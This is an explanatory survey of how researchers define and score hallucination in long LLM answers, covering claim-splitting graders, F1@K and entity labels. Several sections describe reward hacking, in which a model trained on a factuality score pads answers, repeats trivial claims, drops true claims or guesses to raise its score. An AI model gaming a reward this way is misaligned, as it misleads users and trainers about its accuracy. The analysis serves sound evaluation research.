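# Measuring hallucination in long factual answers from language models, and whether factuality rewards reduce it

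## What counts as a hallucination, and how a reward trains a model

A large language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. When asked for a biography or an account of a disease, it usually writes something fluent and mostly right, but with some invented details, which researchers call hallucinations. These cause the most trouble in long-form answers, which run a paragraph or more and contain many separate factual claims, because the style doesn't show readers which claims to check. Researchers now score such answers against evidence, and some use the scores as rewards in training so that the model learns to produce higher-scoring answers. Whether the answers also become more truthful depends on what the scorers count as a hallucination and on how the reward changes the model.

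### Four statements about one engineer

Suppose someone asks a model about Ilse Varga, an invented bridge engineer, and gets this:

> Ilse Varga grew up in Szeged. Her best-known work, the Lenta Bridge, opened in 1958. She also taught evening classes in technical drawing for eleven years. She was the finest engineer of her generation.

A researcher has one encyclopedia entry to check it against. The entry confirms Szeged. It gives 1958 as the year work on the bridge began and 1964 as the year it opened, so the model has the date wrong. It doesn't mention evening classes, though Varga did teach them, and a staff register in a college archive would prove it. The praise is an opinion, so no document could settle it.

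So the bridge date is false, while the claim about the evening classes is only unsupported. The researcher cannot tell from the entry alone whether that claim is true or invented, because the entry would be the same in either case.

What counts as a hallucination also depends on what the user asked for. If the user had pasted in the entry and asked for a summary, the evening classes would be an error against the document, whether or not they were true. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the two standards lead to different judgments. A passage in the prompt places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call that a hallucination, while a researcher who works on general question answering might not.

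Models write most long-form factual answers from memory, without a source document in the prompt. A grader (the model or pipeline that labels claims as supported or not) searches for evidence afterwards and checks the claims against it. That evidence is always an incomplete record of the facts.

### The definitions in use

One early definition, still common, comes from summarization, where there is always a source document. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted any span that the document did not support as a hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document, as the bridge date does with 1958. An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside it, like the evening classes. Their annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries.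 Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong, so "unsupported" was a fair proxy for "false" for the systems of 2020. Maynez and colleagues called the true ones "factual hallucinations" and were willing to accept them in a good summary.

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, extended the split to translation, dialogue and other tasks. They also distinguished faithfulness, which is agreement with the source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. The older scheme did not fit chatbots that answer without any source well, and Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, made faithfulness and factuality the main division. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or is hard to check against them, and a faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions,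 the supplied context or the answer's own logic. Under factuality they include "overclaims", which lack general validity because of subjective bias. Varga's praise would probably count as an overclaim. Later surveys keep both splits. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define the phenomenon as fluent text that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence", which covers the evening classes as well as the bridge because either condition is enough.

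Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, object to this merger. They reserve "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. For example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 may name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer has been wrong since Paris 2024, but they would not call it a hallucination because it is consistent with the training data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, use "procedural hallucination" for an answer that is true by luck, with no basis in the training data. These definitions are hard to apply because outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia instead, assuming that most advanced models trained on it.

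Other recent proposals count only false claims as hallucinations. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe hallucinations as plausible falsehoods. Liu and colleagues ask evaluators to state a reference world (what counts as true), a view (what the model could see) and a conflict policy (which source to follow when sources disagree). Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and only false claims count as hallucinations. *HalluWorld* (2026) applies this scheme to settings such as chess, where, unlike in a biography, the rules and the position determine whether each claim is true.

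Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, also require that a hallucination be stated with confidence. "Opened in 1958" is a hallucination, while "I'm not sure, possibly 1958" is expressed uncertainty. They then rephrase the question. If the model answers 1964 to some rephrasing, the error is a "semantic illusion"; if it never does and never expresses doubt, the error is a "confabulation". Few researchers draw the line where they do. In their audit of 91 papers, 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error.

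Applied to Varga, the definitions give these verdicts:

| Is it a hallucination? | Szeged | Bridge opened in 1958 | Evening classes | Finest engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic/extrinsic split, with the entry as source | No | Yes, intrinsic | Yes, extrinsic | Yes, extrinsic |
| Factuality, judged by real-world facts | No | Yes, contradiction | No, once someone finds the register | Yes, overclaim |
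| Consistency with training data | No | Yes, unless some training text gives 1958 | Only if no training text mentions them | No, if some training text supports it |
| False in a reference world (the entry) | No | Yes | No, unknown | No, unknown |
| Confident incorrectness | No | Yes | No | No, there is no correct answer to miss |

Measured rates diverge in the evening-classes column. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had seven language models grade 900 answers to short factual questions. One prompt told the grader to flag anything the reference answer did not support, and another told it to flag only contradictions and untrue specifics. A human annotator using the second criterion found hallucinations in 51% of the answers from one small model, Mistral-7B. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 flagged 99% of the same answers under the first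 prompt and 59% under the second. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 54% and 52%, so two capable graders with identical instructions were not applying the same criterion. The reference answers were very short, which probably makes the gap between GPT-5.4's two rates wider than it would be with a full encyclopedia article.

No single definition of hallucination has become standard. It is safest to use the word broadly, for content stated as fact that is false or that the chosen evidence does not support, and to state the criterion used alongside every reported number.

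### Why one verdict fails for a long answer

A request for Varga's biography is knowledge-intensive. *KILT* (Petroni, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for tasks, such as fact checking and open-domain question answering, that need a large external source of knowledge. Rewriting a paragraph in simpler English would not qualify.

For a short question, one verdict per answer works well enough. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, bases a theory on such verdicts. An output scores 1 if it contains any hallucination and 0 if it contains none, and the average score is the model's "hallucination risk". Kalai and colleagues use a similar simplification, but concede that for a biography it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination.

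If an answer contains 50 claims, each correct with probability *p* independently of the others, the whole answer is free of error with probability *p*⁵⁰. At *p* = 0.8 that happens about once in 70,000 answers, and at *p* = 0.9 about once in 200. Training that raised *p* from 0.8 to 0.9 would halve the average number of errors per answer, from ten to five, but the share of answers with at least one error would fall only from practically 100% to 99.5%. Researchers therefore score long answers claim by claim, or entity by entity, where an entity is a name, date, number or other checkable span in the text.

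### How a reward changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and so to every possible answer. When it is run several times on the same prompt with some randomness, it produces different answers. Reinforcement learning uses this variation. The trainer samples some answers, gives each a score (the reward), and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less. The trainer then repeats the process with new answers from the adjusted model.

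In the best-known version of reward training, as Huang and colleagues describe it, people rank pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and its predictions serve as the reward. A factuality reward replaces those predictions with an estimate of factual correctness, such as the share of an answer's claims that a grader labels as supported.

Pushed hard enough, this process can drag a model toward strange text that happens to score well. Trainers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model, and the goal becomes to maximize

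average reward − β × KL(current model ‖ original model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities have moved apart, and β sets the price of moving.

A score of 0.7 can be good or bad, depending on what the model usually scores on that prompt. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional network to predict the reward, and reinforces answers that score above the prediction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) drops the extra network and compares answers to the same prompt with each other. Suppose four biographies of Varga score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, 0.7, and divides by its standard deviation, about 0.14. The best answer gets +1.4, the worst gets −1.4, and the two in the middle get zero, so their rewards don't change the model. Both algorithms also limit how much one update can change the model.

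In the basic version of this procedure, the score covers the whole biography, so it doesn't show which sentences raised or lowered it. Training also can only reinforce what the model already produces sometimes. If one sample in ten correctly dates the opening of the bridge to 1964, training can make that the usual answer. If no sample ever gives that year, the reward can't directly teach it, but it can still teach the model to leave the date out.

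Preference training works from stored answers instead. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. To train for factuality, a researcher can sample two biographies, have a grader score both, and mark the higher-scoring one as better. Training then makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. It measures both probabilities against the original model's, so the restraint on drift is built into the method. Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) uses single answers marked as good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs.

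Stored answers become outdated as the model changes, because it develops new habits that the grader never scores unless the trainer collects new answers, as some do between rounds. With PPO and GRPO, the grader scores fresh answers from the model at every step. This keeps the feedback up to date, but it also gives the model many more chances to produce answers that the grader scores wrongly.

### Reward hacking and held-out tests

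Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what its designers wanted to measure. Suppose the reward for Varga's biography is the share of its claims that the encyclopedia entry supports. Correcting the bridge date raises the reward, but so does deleting the true claim about evening classes or mentioning Szeged twice more in different words. If the grader skips opinions, the model can also add praise without lowering the reward. A badly chosen reward can even make hallucination worse. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how a reward that favors length and confidence over accuracy shifts a model toward detailed fabrication.

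Liu and colleagues ask what is being measured when a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". The question is more pressing for factuality rewards, because the score used to evaluate the model is often similar to the one used to train it. A lower hallucination score may therefore not mean that the model hallucinates less.

The usual way to find out is a held-out test, which uses material that the trainer did not use. A study can change any one of four things while keeping the rest the same as in training. New prompts about engineers who never appeared in training guard against memorized answers. A new subject area, such as medicine, shows whether the improvement extends beyond biographies. A new grader, either another model or a group of people, shows whether the model learned tricks that work only on the old one. A new evidence source, such as the open web or the college archive, shows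 whether the model has merely learned to stick to what the encyclopedia covers.

Bang and colleagues generate new questions for every evaluation, which protects against leaked prompts but would not address a grader or encyclopedia shared by training and testing. If a study changes only the prompts, a better score may mean that the model has learned what its grader tends to accept and applies this to questions about new people. Researchers have to change the grader, the evidence or both to distinguish this from an improvement in factual accuracy.

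## Scoring an answer claim by claim

A reward such as the share of supported claims needs a procedure that splits an answer into claims and labels each one. Researchers first built such procedures for evaluation, and three of them shaped later work. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) asked models for biographies and checked every claim against Wikipedia. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2024) released SAFE, which checks claims through Google Search, and LongFact, a set of fact-seeking prompts that GPT-4 wrote on 38 topics. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) adapted the approach to answers that mix facts with advice, opinions and examples.

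These methods are still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5, and *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) labels claims by FActScore's protocol and then applies SAFE's scoring formula. The steps have stayed much the same: split the answer into claims, make each claim understandable on its own, drop claims that can't be checked, find evidence, label each claim, and combine the labels into a score.

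### From prose to a list of claims

A sentence is too large a unit to score as simply supported or unsupported. In the biographies that ChatGPT wrote for Min and colleagues, a sentence held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. FActScore therefore prompts a language model, with some worked examples, to split one sentence at a time into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. The biographies in the original study yielded 26 to 41 atomic facts on average, depending on the model that wrote them.

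The four sentences about Ilse Varga might become seven claims: she grew up in Szeged; the Lenta Bridge is her work; it opened in 1958; she taught evening classes; the classes were in technical drawing; she taught them for eleven years; she was the finest engineer of her generation. If the encyclopedia entry credits her with the bridge, it supports two of the seven. The sentence about evening classes is true but missing from the entry, and because it was split into three claims, it counts against the answer three times.

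A claim may not make sense outside its paragraph. FActScore doesn't replace pronouns and vague references, so its lists contain claims such as "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", which doesn't identify the film. This does limited harm when the grader checks every claim against one known person's page. SAFE searches the whole web, so its claims must name what they refer to, and it makes an extra model call for each claim to replace vague references. VeriScore adds the context during extraction. The model is given one marked sentence, along with up to three sentences before it, one after it and the user's question. It then writes claims from the marked sentence that make sense on their own.

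The methods differ most in which claims they exclude from the score. Human annotators for FActScore could mark claims as irrelevant to the prompt, but those claims still counted in the total. ChatGPT's published score of 58.3% is the share of all its claims, relevant or not, that were supported. Excluding the irrelevant claims would have raised the score to about 65%.

SAFE has a model judge whether each claim is relevant to the question, and removes the claims that fail. Song and colleagues ran this check on five texts containing 211 claims. It removed 11% of them, and 58% of the removed claims were relevant. For example, one answer to a question about what beautifully decorated castles had looked like inside described an Italian castle, and SAFE removed the claim about when it was built. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, left the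 check out of their grader because they saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they studied. That is a fair reason to omit it when evaluating ordinary models, but a weaker one in training, where a model rewarded for true claims can earn more by adding irrelevant ones.

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, meaning those that describe an event or state that an outside source could confirm. It skips opinions, advice, hypotheticals and personal experience. It would drop Varga's "finest engineer" as an opinion, but keep a true remark about the weather in Szeged because it doesn't check relevance. The filter seems to respond to content, since it found 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's continuations of passages from nonfiction books and 0.03 in its stories. Three annotators compared VeriScore's lists of claims with SAFE's on the same texts, and preferred VeriScore's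 in 93% of their judgments. They complained that SAFE's lists included trivia ("3.2 is a number") and overlapping claims.

### Evidence and labels

FActScore takes its evidence from Wikipedia. In the automated version, a search tool retrieves passages, and a model reads them with the claim and answers "True or False?" A stricter variant labels a claim as supported only if it also passes a second, statistical test. Min and colleagues define the label as support by a chosen source, rather than truth. They explicitly assume that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions roughly hold there.

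A single page may not have enough evidence to check every claim in an answer. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty mentions that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's page doesn't support this, but the film's page does.

SAFE widens the search, but it is slower and more expensive. For each claim, a model writes up to five Google queries, and a final call gives the verdict. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) counts thirteen calls for one relevant claim: two for rewriting and the relevance check, five to write queries, five searches and one verdict. Zhao and colleagues measured about 28 minutes and 49 cents per answer when the calls ran one after another, against 40 seconds and two cents for FActScore. Researchers sometimes replace the Google search to save money. *FactAlign* (2024) uses SAFE with Wikipedia instead, and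 reports that the number of supported claims correlated at 0.93 with the original's. The correlation was lower, at 0.82, for the number of unsupported claims, which is the count that matters for hallucination.

VeriScore searches once per claim, using the claim as the query, and gives the grader the titles, snippets and links of up to ten results. It started with three labels (supported, contradicted and inconclusive) but merged the last two into "unsupported" because contradictions were rare. Human annotators who used the search results to label 320 claims found 55% supported, under 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. "Unsupported" in VeriScore therefore mostly means that the search results neither supported nor contradicted the claim.

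Song and colleagues then tried to settle 15 of the inconclusive claims by hand. Two were too vague to check. The full web page confirmed one, and further searching weakly contradicted another. The other eleven remained inconclusive. A VeriScore precision of 55% therefore doesn't mean that 45% of the claims are false.

| Step | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Everything, sentence by sentence | Everything, with nearly the same prompt | Verifiable events and states only |
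| Restore context | No | Separate rewrite of each claim | During extraction |
| Discard | Nothing in the automated version | Claims judged irrelevant | Opinions, advice, fiction |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Up to five Google searches per claim | One Google search per claim |
| Score | Precision | F1@K | F1@K, with K set for each subject area |

It is unclear how well SAFE works across its 38 topics. According to Song and colleagues, its developers compared it with human labels only on FActScore's biographies, and applied it only to the half of LongFact that asks about particular objects, people and places, leaving out the prompts about concepts.

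### What newer verifiers change

Using factuality as a training reward can mean scoring thousands of answers, so half an hour per answer is too slow. Even VeriScore needs about 60 calls for an answer of 14 sentences: one extraction per sentence, then a search and a verdict for each of 23 claims. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) combines the extractions and verdicts into a single model call. It uses the answer's sentences, unedited, as search queries, pools the snippets, and gives them with the answer to a small model trained to output the claims and their labels together. It runs 6.6 times faster than VeriScore, and its scores for individual answers correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80. Because its training labels came from VeriScore, the correlation measures how well it reproduces VeriScore's judgments, including the mistaken ones.

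Other changes concern when to search and how to interpret the results. BAFE, the grader Zhao and colleagues built, first checks claims against a Wikipedia page, then sends only the unsupported ones to Google, with one query each. This cut the cost per answer to about seven cents. FIRE, another 2025 system, keeps searching until it can label the claim. *FactReasoner* (2025) drops the assumption that the evidence never conflicts, and evaluates claims and passages together instead of one claim at a time.

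EAVer, from September 2026, trains one model to run the whole check. The model lists the claims and marks each with a confidence level and the entity it concerns. Claims about the same entity form a group. If the model is highly confident about every claim in a group, it labels them without searching. Otherwise it searches for evidence on the group as a whole, writes a short memo on what it found, and uses the memo to label the claims. The memo stays in context, so the model can use it for later claims too. In the Varga example, one search could cover both Szeged and the evening classes, whereas VeriScore would run a separate search for each claim.

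Zheng and colleagues taught this routine by giving the correct labels to a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, and having it produce worked demonstrations with real searches. They kept 1,447 of these and trained smaller models to imitate them without seeing the labels. An optional second stage uses direct preference optimization on pairs of transcripts that share the same searches and evidence but differ in their verdicts, so that the training changes how the model judges claims but not how it searches.

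On the same test answers, EAVer averaged about three searches per answer, compared with 107 for SAFE, 19 for VeriScore and 16 for VeriFastScore. EAVer also matched the reference labels better overall than the other search-based methods, though on a human-labelled test it marked 36% of unsupported claims as supported.

A verifier that skips searches may never check a familiar-seeming claim against evidence. On one of the two tests, EAVer correctly labelled 85% of its high-confidence claims but only 67% of its medium-confidence claims, its lowest accuracy at any confidence level. Medium-confidence claims often concern familiar things with a confusing detail, such as a Nobel Prize for 1921 that the laureate received in 1922. Used as a reward, such a verifier could under-penalize the errors it shares with the model being trained. Methods that search more have less risk of this.

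### From labels to a score

Let T be the number of claims in an answer and S the number that are supported. Factual precision is

P = S / T

FActScore is the average of P over all the prompts that the model answers. It doesn't penalize refusals or short answers, so a model can raise its score by declining hard questions or saying less. Min and colleagues acknowledged this and advised researchers to report the refusal rate and the number of claims alongside the score. In their tests, GPT-4 made about 61 claims per biography, and the small model Alpaca 7B made 17.

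Shorter answers also tend to be more precise even when they aren't shortened to raise the score. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, and precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. They tested whether early errors caused later ones and found only a weak, short-lived effect. The better explanation was that the model uses up the facts it recalls reliably and moves on to ones it recalls less reliably.

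To stop short answers from winning automatically, SAFE adds a form of recall. A researcher chooses a target K, the number of supported claims that a complete answer should contain, and computes

R_K = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K)

with F1@K set to zero if no claim is supported. The harmonic mean stays low if either part is low. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and many other studies use the formula in this form.

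Suppose K is 20 and a model writes an answer of 20 claims, 12 of them supported. An editor makes two other versions. One keeps only five of the supported claims, and the other keeps the whole original and adds eight true claims unrelated to the question.

| Answer | Supported / total | P | R_K | F1@20 | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 / 20 | .60 | .60 | .60 | 8 |
| Cut | 5 / 5 | 1.00 | .25 | .40 | 0 |
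| Padded | 20 / 28 | .71 | 1.00 | .83 | 8 |

The cut answer has the highest precision but the lowest F1@20. The padded answer has the highest F1@20, although it contains the same eight unsupported claims as the original and is more tedious to read. A perfect relevance check would bring its F1@20 back down to .60, but VeriScore has no such check and would leave it at .83.

The formula also creates an incentive to guess. As long as S is below K, it simplifies to

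F1@K = 2S / (T + K)

Adding one more claim therefore raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being supported is greater than half the current score. The original answer scores .60, so adding any claim with a better than 30% chance of being supported would raise its expected score. A model trained on F1@K could learn to add details that are more likely wrong than right, until it has K supported claims. After that, recall can't rise, and a new claim raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be supported than the average existing claim.

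The score depends heavily on K, and nobody has a principled way to choose it. The cut answer would score .77 with K at 8, beating the original's .75, but it would score lower than the original with K at 9. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims across all the models they compared in a subject area, which gave 11 for everyday chatbot requests and 32 for LongFact. A model's score therefore depends partly on how many claims the other models produce. Answer length can also change the score substantially. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged 43.5 and another 56.0, and Song and colleagues attribute the lower score to shorter answers, of about nine sentences compared with sixteen.

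Later studies use the name F1@K but calculate it differently. *FactAlign* sets K to 100 and asks the model for as many details as possible. *Only Say What You Know* sets K to the median number of supported claims instead of all claims. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* measures recall against the facts in a reference answer. Rajendhran and colleagues define recall as T/K, capped at 1, so unsupported claims also count toward it. Under their definition, the original answer would have a recall of 1 and a score of .75 instead of .60. F1@K scores from different papers are therefore rarely comparable. Even within one study, changing the pool of models can move the score of identical answers by more than .1, according to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026).

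Some researchers have stopped using K. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls it a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports precision alongside the number of supported claims. *Beyond Precision* (2026) replaces it with a list of facts that a good answer to the question should cover. The count seems safer for comparing a model before and after training because it shows directly whether the model has become more accurate or only briefer, although it doesn't reveal padding.

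### How finely to split

The score also depends on how the splitter divides the answer into claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) uses the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic." Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher, but not a food critic. A coarse splitter might produce two claims, that Babbage was a French mathematician and that he was a philosopher and food critic. Both are false, so precision is zero. A finer splitter produces four claims (mathematician, philosopher, food critic, French), and precision is 50%. An inaccurate splitter might add that Babbage was an engineer, which would raise the score because it is true, even though the sentence doesn't mention it.

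Wanner and colleagues found equally clear differences in real data when they split a fixed set of biographies from twelve models by several methods. Depending on the method, the average number of claims per biography that were supported by the original sentences ranged from 20.0 to 42.3, and the FActScores changed too. Their preferred method, which produces the most claims, follows Bertrand Russell's idea that an atomic fact consists of one thing having a property or being related to another.

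Splitting an answer into smaller claims isn't obviously better. *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) notes that researchers have long disagreed about what makes a claim atomic. "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986", an example from *Molecular Facts* (2024), could be one claim or three. Fine splitting also gives more weight to statements that divide easily. SAFE turned one remark about Longwood House, Napoleon's residence on Saint Helena, into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. Splitting may not help at all when the task is only to decide whether a document supports a sentence. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that it took two to four times the computation and brought no consistent gain in accuracy.

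Some sentences lose their meaning when split. Song and colleagues cite a claim that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as one of the best martial artists in the world. Evidence for both the victory and the reputation would not show that one solidified the other. They keep such claims whole, so their claims are longer (12 words on average in answers to everyday "explain this" questions, compared with 7 for FActScore's) and harder to confirm from a search snippet.

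Keeping claims whole makes each error lower the score more. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example that France has a population of 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding its overseas departments. VeriScore treats this as one claim, so the whole claim scores zero if the year is wrong. Splitting it may produce "France has a population of 64.5 million", which nobody can check properly without the year and the exclusion. TriQua keeps the qualifiers attached to the core statement and has the grader identify the wrong part. The core and each qualifier count as one unit each, so a wrong year loses one unit out of three. On 157 ChatGPT biographies with human labels, TriQua's average error relative to the human scores was 4–10% lower than VeriScore's, depending on the model used. The gain is modest, probably because the problem is not severe for simple biographies.

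Restoring context can also create duplicate claims. If the splitter adds a person's profession to every claim to make clear who is meant, the profession is counted as a claim many times. When *DnDScore* (2024) removed such duplicates, FActScores changed by less than two points for most methods, but by almost four for the one that added context before splitting.

### Repeated and trivial claims

A few accidental duplicates do little harm, but deliberate repetition can ruin precision as a measure. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *CORE* that a biography of Joe Biden that repeats ten times that he is human would have perfect precision. Models they trained to produce obvious or repetitive text reached more than 80% precision while conveying almost nothing. F1@K doesn't solve this problem, because every repetition that the splitter lists as a separate claim raises S.

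Their remedy is a filter between splitting and checking. It picks the set of claims with the greatest total weight, on the condition that no claim in the set implies another, which removes paraphrases. The weight measures how surprising a claim is:

weight = −log P(claim | what is obvious about any such subject)

For biographies, the background includes obvious statements such as "this is a person" and "this person is famous". A claim that is 90% likely given that background has a weight of about 0.1, and one that is 1% likely has a weight of 4.6. In practice the filter subtracts a small amount from the weights so that claims that add almost no information drop out, and only the remaining claims count toward precision.

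The filter might not help with the padded answer above, because the eight extra claims could all be different and surprising but irrelevant to the question. Jiang and colleagues offer an optional relevance weighting for such cases, but this requires the same kind of judgment that often went wrong in SAFE.

### True claims, false portrait

True claims can combine into a false answer, and checking them one at a time doesn't catch this. Chiang and Lee (2024) give an example in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*. They asked a Llama model for a biography of Dick Hanley, a name shared by a swimmer and an American football figure. The model described one man, with the swimmer's birth year (1936) and the football figure's year of death (1970). No such man existed, but the biography's FActScore is 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim in it.

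To find out how common this is, they collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia, and gave models five retrieved passages to write from. Their revised scoring method, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person. It then matches each group to the Wikipedia page that fits best and checks the group's claims against that page alone. A claim that is true only of a namesake therefore counts as unsupported.

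Human annotators scored 100 paragraphs from each of three models with both FActScore and D-FActScore. Llama-13b-chat scored 94.8% on FActScore and 78.4% on D-FActScore, while Tulu, another open model, scored 91.9% and 83.2%, so Llama was ahead of Tulu only on FActScore. Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which FActScore rewards, but worse at distinguishing the people. ChatGPT had a smaller drop, from 98.3% to 92.1%, because it usually wrote a separate biography for each person. An automated version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order but showed a drop for Llama only about half as large.

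The gap should be much smaller for ordinary prompts, because these names were chosen to be confusing and the passages put the namesakes side by side. But graders such as SAFE and VeriScore search the whole web separately for each claim, so they have no fixed page to limit them to one person. EAVer's groups may not solve the problem either, because a group labeled only with a name could cover both Hanleys.

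Combining true claims can mislead even when no names are confused. Chiang and Lee imagine a sentence stating that Tokyo has about 14 million people because no mountain in Japan is higher than Mount Fuji. Both claims are true, but the "because" is nonsense. A splitter that separates the claims drops the "because", and D-FActScore doesn't catch the error either. True statements can also mislead when they put events in the wrong order. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) tests graders on false stories assembled from true statements, and proposes a score, DoveScore, that also checks the order of events. DoveScore reached 65 on a scale where guessing gets 50 and perfectly separating true stories from false ones gets 100.

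## Scoring an answer by its names, dates and other entities

Another drawback of splitting an answer into claims is that the claims are new sentences, so a verdict on one doesn't show which words of the answer are wrong. Some researchers therefore label pieces of the original text instead. In the Varga biography, they would label "Szeged" as supported and "1958" as unsupported. Each label also applies to the tokens (words or word fragments) inside the piece, so researchers can use the labels to train a detector that scores each token as the model produces it. Such a detector could flag "1958" immediately, whereas SAFE and VeriScore need a finished sentence and then a web search.

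The scored pieces of an answer are usually entities, because names, dates and numbers have clear boundaries in the text. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) states the other assumption behind this approach, that a false claim typically contains an invented or misused entity.

### Entity counts before 2023

Scoring text by its entities comes from research on summarization. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) reported that summarizers' mistakes most often involved names, numbers and pronouns. *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (Nan, Nallapati and colleagues, 2021) scored a summary by the share of its named entities that also appear in the source. One summary stated that people in Italy and the Netherlands drink fewer cups of coffee than people in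 the UK. The article never mentioned the UK, so the summary scores two out of three.

A name that is missing from the source may still be correct. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, labelled 2,838 entities in 800 summaries of BBC articles. They could not infer 862 of the entities from the article, but 441 of those were true. The other 421 were either false or could not be proved or disproved by a web search. A year earlier, Maynez and colleagues had found that more than 90% of such additions were wrong. The results probably differ partly because the earlier annotators often marked a whole summary as one hallucinated span, rather than labelling single entities.

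Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, applied the idea to a model's open-ended continuations of a prompt. Their error rate is the share of named entities that don't appear on the relevant Wikipedia page. It fell from 63.7% for a model with 126 million parameters to 33.3% for one with 530 billion. On 200 continuations, the error rate correlated at −0.77 with one expert's factuality judgments, but only at −0.46 with a majority vote that included two crowd workers.

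Matching names and dates against a page takes little compute, but it can accept false claims. Varga's encyclopedia entry gives 1958 as the year work on the bridge began, so a program that only looks for the string "1958" would wrongly accept it as the opening date.

### HalluEntity

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, built an entity-labelled dataset from existing human labels. They started with 183 ChatGPT responses to biography requests from the FActScore study, which included a human label for each claim, and dropped the refusals, leaving 157 biographies. They then used GPT-4o to map the labels onto the original words and corrected the results by hand. For example, "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia" contains a true claim about the date and a false one about the town. Because the two claims differ only in the date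 and the town, the date is labelled true, the town is labelled false, and the shared words are labelled true by default.

The resulting dataset, HalluEntity, has 18,785 entities, about 120 per biography, and 15% of them are hallucinated. This rate is hard to compare with others because "entity" here includes words such as "is" and "an". For example, the instructions to GPT-4o include a short passage about the actress Marianne McAndrew in which four of the eight claims are false, an error rate of 50%. The same passage has 28 entities, including commas, and four of them are false, which lowers the error rate to 14%.

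Yeh and colleagues used the dataset to test whether hallucinations are more common where a model is uncertain, for example where it spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. They computed five uncertainty scores with each of 17 open models, which read the ChatGPT biographies rather than writing their own. The usual measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated entity has a higher score than a randomly chosen supported one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

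With Llama 3 8B, three of the five scores reached only 0.57. The best, Focus, reached 0.78. Focus considers only keywords, and raises a word's score if earlier words it depends on had high uncertainty. At its best threshold, Focus found 66% of the hallucinated entities, but only 38% of the entities it flagged were hallucinated. Using the larger Llama 3 70B made almost no difference, with Focus again reaching 0.78.

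The main problem seems to be that even correct names are hard to predict. Focus often flagged them, including the film title *A Bronx Tale*. The results might have been better if each model had scored its own text, since another model's uncertainty is only indirect evidence of what ChatGPT had learned.

### Labels from web search

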